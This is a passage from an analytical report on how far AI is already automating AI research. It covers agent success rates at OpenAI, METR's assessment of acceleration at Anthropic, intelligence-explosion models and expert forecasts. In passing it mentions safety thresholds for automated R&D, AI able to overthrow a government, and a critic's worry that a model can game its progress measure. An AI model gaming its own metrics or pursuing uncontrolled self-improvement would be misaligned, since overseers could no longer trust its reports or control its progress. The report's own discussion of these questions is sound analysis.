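These rates could be too high, because AI judges can be lenient, as the Center for AI Safety found with freelance projects. The rates could also understate the improvement since March, because researchers have been giving agents longer and higher-level tasks as the agents get better.

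The kind of task matters as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. This is surprising because models do best at programming on public tests. As recently as March, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) described monitoring a large run as particularly tricky because it takes rules of thumb and quick interventions.

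In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates are consistent with that claim mainly because the definition allows for human direction. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

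OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth paying for. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and OpenAI put the figure at $2,400 in October. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users use up to $23,000 a day. In August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. One team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because agents now do much of the troubleshooting. Agents still do very little high-level planning.

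### Twelve minutes or 27 hours

Naam thinks figures like these discredit forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks. Naam compares estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. For the benchmark estimate, Naam converts a model's score on Epoch AI's general index into a METR time horizon, which gives 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes, or 133 times shorter. Comparable data in Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model give a horizon of about nine minutes, 177 times shorter than the benchmark estimate.

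The ratios are smaller when Naam compares models of the same capability, with the benchmark estimate at 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied.

One of the three objections Naam records is that Epoch AI's index may be a poor basis for the conversion. METR's own measurements offer a check, since the 27 hours it found in November at 50% success correspond to about 5.4 hours at 80%. That is still 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and 36 times Google's nine minutes. The conversion may exaggerate the 133-fold gap, but it can hardly account for the 33-fold one.

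Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google understate what the best AI can do. This weakens the comparison with the best model of September, but does little to weaken the ratios of 33 and 41, which already allow for differences between models.

The last objection, that some tasks cannot be done at all, is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible or that depend on a file nobody can find, whereas METR checks that its tasks are feasible. If more than a fifth of real requests were impossible, no model or person could succeed at 80% of them, however short they were.

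A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The S-shaped curve that METR uses can be fitted to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two bands:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | October, if a fifth of tasks were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 44 minutes |

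The curve rests on only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the calculation comes close to Naam's 12 minutes and reproduces the slow growth at 80%. At 50%, the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months, so the horizon for real work is growing more slowly, but the difference is much smaller than the 80% figures suggest. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, the gap at 80% would shrink from about 20-fold to about sevenfold.

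Some of the remaining difference between OpenAI's and METR's results may come from how each determines human time. METR times people who are new to a project, and a task that takes them 27 hours might take an insider only 1.5 to 5.5. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an insider would take, its 50% horizon of 2.2 hours agrees with METR's result.

Naam is therefore right about the present, because a company that leaves an agent alone for three days on the strength of the "27 hours" figure will be disappointed most of the time. The claim that AI is improving much more slowly than the benchmarks imply is weaker, because it depends on the 80% threshold, where impossible tasks distort the figures most.

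### What Anthropic says about Claude's share of the work

Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI about which tasks succeed. Its best-known figure is the share of its code that Claude writes. This was 80% in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and over 90% in September, according to the company's filing for its planned share sale. The code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the same filing. By June, human review of this code had become the bottleneck.

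In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work Claude led. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it has the same weakness as OpenAI's classifier, and deciding who led a project takes more judgement than deciding whether a program runs. But if the raters were about equally lenient in both months, leniency alone probably can't explain such a steep rise.

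### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an outside group, has examined whether all this activity makes Anthropic's models improve faster, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

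METR saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's general index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

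The estimated speed-up depends on how METR does the analysis, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the speed-up falls to 1.4. METR offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, without unreleased models, the scores could show a single jump in spring 2026 and an otherwise unchanged pace.

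METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, that means it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, but it thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders cannot check METR's guess that AI caused the speed-up. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for the guess and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, although METR could still say that it found none likely to prevent further acceleration in the coming year. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

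There are some grounds for that trust. The finding went against what several informed people expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic in May, when it found that a staff survey in one of the company's risk reports provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing.

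Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. One of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

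The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. To cross it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

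### From lines of code to faster progress

A 45-fold rise in code, a 46% success rate and a doubled pace of progress can all be accurate, because they measure different things. Labour uplift, or how many times faster people get through their work, is a fourth measure.

| Quantity | A recent figure | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Code volume | Over 45 times the 2024 level per Anthropic engineer | Extra lines may be padding, or programs nobody needed |
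| Task success | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI | It depends on which tasks researchers hand over |
| Labour uplift | About 12-fold, by Anthropic staff's informal estimates | People judge their own speed badly |
| Speed of progress | About double at Anthropic | The public evidence comes mainly from well-specified tasks |

Growth in code volume overstates how much AI raises research output. Suppose coding and everything else contribute equally to research, with output proportional to the square root of each. A 45-fold rise in useful code would then raise output 6.7-fold. If three quarters of the lines added nothing, the gain would be 3.4-fold. Some discount of this kind is reasonable, because agents make it easy to write charts and tests that nobody would have bothered with before.

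A success rate can make agents look more or less useful than they are, because it leaves out the time people spend checking the results. A researcher who gives agents eight three-hour tasks at a 46% success rate can expect them to finish a little under four, or about 11 hours' worth of work. Checking all eight results takes four hours if each takes half an hour. If each takes an hour and a half, checking takes 12 hours, and the researcher would have done better to work alone.

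Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that uplift also has to be much larger than the speed-up in progress it causes. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units, with computing power still contributing one, algorithms must contribute three times as much as before.

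Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each, tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Allowing for a smaller speed-up and for causes other than AI, Cotra gets a range of four to nine. Discoveries also get harder as the easier ones run out, so the labour uplift must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra tentatively estimates that today's uplift is about tenfold, equivalent to everyone at Anthropic doing ten days' work each day. This is worth more than a staff ten times larger, since large teams lose time to coordination.

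The staff's own estimate of 12-fold is close to Cotra's figure, but it adds little support, because developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed. Cotra's estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. If Anthropic's progress has sped up only 1.4-fold, the same calculation implies that algorithms contribute 1.8 times as much as before and that labour has risen a little over threefold.

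Chan and colleagues argue that no single measure is enough to determine how far AI has automated research. They recommend tracking several, including how researchers spend their time and how a company divides its budget between people and computing. If a company's agents were replacing research labour, both should change. OpenAI's November report covers researchers' time and the cost of agents relative to staff. Similar figures from Anthropic would help outsiders judge whether a tenfold uplift is realistic, and should be less useful to its competitors than the technical evidence it redacted.

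## Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

If AI already multiplies the labour that goes into AI research, the pace of further progress depends heavily on whether the resulting better models multiply it again. In the extreme case, called an intelligence explosion, AI drives progress so fast that years of advances take months or less. Some forecasters expect the automation of all office work within two years and others expect full automation around 2040, largely because they disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen.

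### How the loop works

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with two steps. AI models take over a growing share of research, which enlarges the effective workforce. That workforce then builds better models, which enlarge it again. A company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, but better chips take years to design and manufacture. Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion therefore focus on software and treat the stock of chips as fixed.

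Chan and colleagues estimate that AI could do about 20 million researcher-days of work every day, though they allow for a tenfold error either way. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers. The estimate divides the 10 trillion or so tokens that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate each day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models have used on research tasks of up to eight hours. It assumes that AI will be as good as an expert and cost no more to run than today's models.

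More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because discoveries get harder. Forethought, a research organisation, points out that progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the one before. The usual equation is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the software and *E* is research effort. The exponent *λ* measures how much discovery speeds up as effort increases, and *β* measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make as software improves. Once AI does all the research, doubling *A* also doubles *E*, since the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

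The outcome then depends on the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*. Effort must rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep the percentage growth rate steady while software quality doubles. If *r* is above 1, the required increase is less than a doubling, so the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder and progress accelerates. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, because doubling the effort is then not enough.

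Chan and colleagues use *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. The last column below keeps the same *β* but lowers *λ* to 0.62, to show a case on the other side of the threshold.

| | Strong returns to research (*r* = 1.39) | Weak returns to research (*r* = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort needed to keep pace as quality doubles | 1.65 times as much | 3.1 times as much |
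| Effort available as quality doubles | Twice as much | Twice as much |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 5.9 months |
| Ninth doubling | About two weeks | More than three years |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 12.5 years |

In the first case, progress after 17 months is over ten times faster than it is now. The evidence weakly favours this case. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90% range extends below 1, in one of them to 0.38. Computing power was also growing during the years they studied, so they may have credited researchers with gains that needed bigger computers, which would make the estimates too high. Leaving out improvements made after pretraining lowers the estimates.

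Even weak returns would allow a burst of progress. If automation suddenly made the research workforce a hundred times larger, the same equation gives a 17-fold jump in pace when *λ* is 0.62. Software quality would double about ten times before the pace declined to today's rate. If AI took over research gradually, the same burst would spread over a longer period.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI's speed-up of AI research could already sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's general index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speed-up from Claude, and the company's best models had gained 16 points since early 2025, which works out at about 9% a point. Staff have since guessed that the speed-up is about 12-fold. If Claude gained seven points between the two estimates,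 at the index's recent pace of 14 a year, the latest gains come to 17% a point, just above the threshold. I would not put much weight on that result, because both speed-up figures are self-reported and labour is only part of what research needs.

### Why experiments could stop the loop

The equation leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 large experiments a month. A thousand times as many researchers could choose those experiments much more carefully, but they could not run more of them.

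Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of computing power eventually limits progress, no matter how many AI researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily computing power and research staff can replace each other, using what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which implies easy substitution and an elasticity of 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so experiments at close to frontier size became more expensive.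 The companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as if staff could not replace them. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was indistinguishable from zero.

They had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took the rest. Assuming the wrong ratio would not distort their results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

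Researchers could get around the limit by running smaller experiments. If they can learn how a frontier model will behave from a run a thousandth of the size, the same chips can support a thousand times as many tests. But a single such improvement only postpones the problem. Frontier models keep growing, so AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from relatively smaller runs.

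Partial automation could also produce only a temporary speedup. If AI can improve only one of two training steps that each use half the computation, the total computation can never fall by more than half. Training runs also cause delays, since some now last three months or more.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

METR's assessment of Anthropic persuaded the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development by a substantial amount. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They infer from METR's figures that Anthropic is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI.

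They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, meaning its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research uplift per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
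| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson of Forethought, which assumes that software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Use the project's larger model, keeping only the simulated histories that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between the methods means less than it seems to, because they share much of their evidence. Most rely on Anthropic's staff judging their own speed, on Anthropic's models rating its research, or on METR's estimate. If the true speed-up is closer to the 1.4 that METR found when it included other developers, much of the case for moving the dates weakens.

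In August, even the most aggressive version of the larger model, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this but have not settled on an explanation. They are therefore forecasting from the few simulated histories that happened to match, in a model that has just missed badly. When they also required the histories to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates moved later.

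Simple extrapolations are easier to check. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo assumed that AI was doubling programmers' speed in August 2026, that the gain over normal speed would double every five months, and that AI would replace programmers entirely once the speed-up reached 20-fold. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI would replace programmers in May 2028. If AI was making programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the upper end of METR's last trial, the same calculation gives May 2029.

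Others who took METR's findings seriously changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

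### How AI 2027 has done so far

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which, during 2027, AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in, and the August update put it at 70–90%.

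The scenario overestimated some measures and underestimated others. It predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. It predicted yearly revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew almost exactly as fast as the scenario's underlying model implied, but only two thirds as fast as the project's published curve, which contained an error.

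At 65% of the scenario's speed, AI would progress from automated coding in late 2027 to superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought slower growth in computing power and staff would push those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In February they also judged that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted. By November the project thought this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change in nine months shows that the forecast is very sensitive to the speed-up, which outsiders can barely observe.

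### Patel's argument from mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. For much of the year and a half before making this forecast, he had argued that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back.

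Patel changed his mind in large part because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 a model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

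Patel adds that this weakness should matter less in AI research, because an AI company mainly wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone can explain why. Patel also thinks many advances come from persistence and connecting known ideas. As an example, Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

One critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the difficulty is in defining a measure of progress that a model cannot game. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) proposes several such measures, including how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel accepts that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, including video editing, but expects better learning methods to help across many fields, as the transformer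 did after it was first used for translation.

These measures only partly address Wu's objection, because a result that is easy to score can still take a lot of computing time to obtain. A computer can check most proofs with little computation, but testing a new training method at full scale can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Mathematics has no comparable requirement, so AI's success there is weak evidence about whether experiments will limit AI research.

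### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, bases much of the case for doubt on that limit. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

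Erdil accepts that a loop exists, but doubts that better software could keep multiplying progress through many factors of ten while computing power and real-world data stay roughly fixed. The conflicting estimates of *r* and of the elasticity of substitution support that caution, as does the history of algorithmic progress, much of which appeared only as training runs grew.

Cunningham and colleagues list other reasons an explosion might not happen. AI may quickly use up the easy improvements to algorithms, and much past progress may have come from better data, which can be expensive to produce. If better software is not enough, developers will also need new data centres, and local opposition in the United States helped to cancel at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026. Even if an acceleration happens, it might be narrow, with AI becoming far better at optimising code and algorithms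 but improving slowly at the work most businesses do.

Erdil has erred towards caution before. In 2025, Erdil said on Patel's podcast that AGI was still three decades away. On an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil admitted having been too pessimistic about mathematics and about AI companies' revenue, which Erdil had once expected to take a decade to reach $30 billion or $100 billion a year. AI 2027 overestimated the pace of progress over much the same period in which Erdil underestimated it, which is some reason to expect the truth to fall between them.

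Respondents to a small survey from August 2025 also thought an explosion unlikely. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI, and ten superforecasters, how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. They measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Progress would count as having tripled in speed if effective compute grew by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

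When asked to assume that AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median probability of a tripling to 18%, but the experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%. Neither group thought that success on day-long research tasks would tell them much. The experts put the probability above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted a tripling even then.

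These medians are fragile because the survey had only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The survey also predates everything that changed Patel's mind. METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which makes a tripling look closer, but that estimate covers one company's progress on well-specified tasks, not the whole field's effective compute.

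### Where the camps part

Kokotajlo and Erdil could largely agree on when AI will be able to do AI research and still reach their different forecasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both gave an 80% chance that AI would automate AI research by the end of 2028. If Kokotajlo thought an explosion would follow in 70% of those cases and Erdil thought it would follow in 25%, their overall chances would be 56% and 20%, which match their forecasts. Erdil names the strength of the software loop as the main disagreement.

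The strength of the feedback loop between AI and AI research depends on whether AI can keep learning from experiments that use less computing power. A company could help settle this by giving some teams more AI labour with the same computing power and seeing how much more they discover. Without such data, a faster pace of research at Anthropic could reflect either a strengthening loop or a one-off gain that the need for experiments will soon limit.

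The dates also depend on how much gains in AI research carry over to other work. Patel and Kokotajlo expect an automated researcher to find ways for models to learn quickly from experience, which would remove many of today's weaknesses at once. If it instead mostly found cheaper ways to train models on tasks that software can score, companies could have a superhuman AI researcher and still need people to run client meetings.

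Some evidence for or against these forecasts will arrive soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

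## What researchers, forecasters and economists expect

Kokotajlo and Erdil both study AI professionally, but their dates for full automation differ by more than a decade. Larger groups make less dramatic forecasts. The typical AI expert in recent surveys expects AGI around the middle of the century, and the typical economist expects American growth to stay near its present rate. These forecasts deserve some weight because they come from many people, a good share of whom have no stake in an AI company. But AI has already advanced faster than similar groups predicted in many of their shorter-range forecasts.

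### The LEAP panel's median of 2050

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The institute's demanding definition of AGI measures AI against the 90th-percentile professional. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Panellists then estimated when this would happen, assuming that it did. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* puts the median expert's date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

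The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the experts give an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by their chances for each date gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Even so, the panel's middle view is far from that of the AI Futures forecasters, who think AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

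Panellists also rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity and another 35% that it would rank higher. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question in summer 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one level.

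The median expert on the panel expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had nearly reached that level, at 3.1 hours.

The panel's longer forecast also looks too slow. The median expert expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR's November results imply an 80% horizon of roughly 5.4 hours. Reaching eight hours would take little more than half a doubling, or about two months at the recent pace and four at the older, slower one, so AI would get there in early 2027.

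The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel at least twice since May. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy, while *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible benefits. The institute does not list AGI dates among the topics of either survey, and the second closed on 7 July, before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem. It is therefore unknown how far the autumn's AI results have changed the panel's views.

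### Tasks, occupations and the AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and released them in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. They are best read as a record of what researchers expected at the time, because the respondents had seen only the first of the reasoning models that later greatly improved AI's performance in mathematics and programming.

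The effect of wording is clearest in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The question about occupations produced a date 69 years later than the question about tasks, although both set the same standard, that machines do the work better and more cheaply than people.

In nursing, for example, someone picturing a task may think of taking blood pressure, while someone picturing the occupation may think of a whole night on the ward, with frightened patients and two emergencies at once. Thinking about the whole night brings in tasks that are easy to leave off a list. If respondents thought this way, the question about occupations may have produced more careful answers than the question about tasks.

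AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, and others for the chance by a given year. These questions are logically equivalent, but Sarma and colleagues note that such differences in framing can also shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years.

The analysts then have to turn each person's three answers into a full probability curve and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps take judgement. For example, if one researcher gives a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and another gives 10%, averaging their probabilities gives 50%, which neither of them believes.

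The estimated dates also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the estimate for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the one for occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys gave researchers reason to reconsider, but such a large shift in one year shows that the occupations estimate was never precise. Sarma and colleagues give more weight to the direction of change than to the dates themselves, because forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier and now centre on the 2030s.

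Critics also question whether the respondents are representative. Only about 15% of those invited took part in 2023. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader argued that researchers unworried about AI may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently, but credited the team with trying to limit this bias. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method, perhaps partly because the write-up of the 2022 survey was terse.

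Where researchers work may affect survey results as much as their willingness to reply. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). All groups accepted that AI might improve itself, but academics were more sceptical than company staff that this would lead to explosive growth. Company staff see unreleased models, but they also chose to work at companies founded on the belief that such models will be powerful, and many own shares in those companies. A survey of mostly academics would produce a different forecast date from a survey of mostly company staff, and it isn't obvious which group to trust more.

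### Who was too slow and who was too fast

In October 2026 Todd, who had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared a set of forecasts for 2025 and 2026 with what happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress.

| Forecast | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most panellists) | 94% by September 2026 |
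| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, again well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (AI 2027) | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
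| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, but not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

The error on mathematics was by far the largest. Todd himself gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. He had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". The LEAP experts did better than the conference researchers. In their first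 report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. A success in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but it must have come much sooner than most of them expected.

Todd gives two reasons for the other misses. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster pace would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve. While scores on a hard test are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so they go from 2% to 4%, 8% and 16%. A forecaster who sees the first step and keeps adding two points will expect 8% when the true figure is 16%.

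Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at a different survey, with more accurate forecasts. Its median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median forecast was also about right on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, but too low on simple computer tasks, where it was 60% and AI reached 72.6%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with a forecast of 62% and a result of 82%. The claim that "almost everyone was too slow" is therefore too strong for 2025, though it fits most of the forecasts for 2026 that Todd collected.

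Some well-known predictions about AI have failed because they expected progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public claims, five of which had been settled by September 2026. The only success was the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code that year. Claude was writing more than 90% of the code at Anthropic by September 2026, which fits Todd's rule of thumb about company leaders. Five claims are far too few to estimate anyone's error rate, and a website that selects the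 most prominent claims will tend to pick bold ones.

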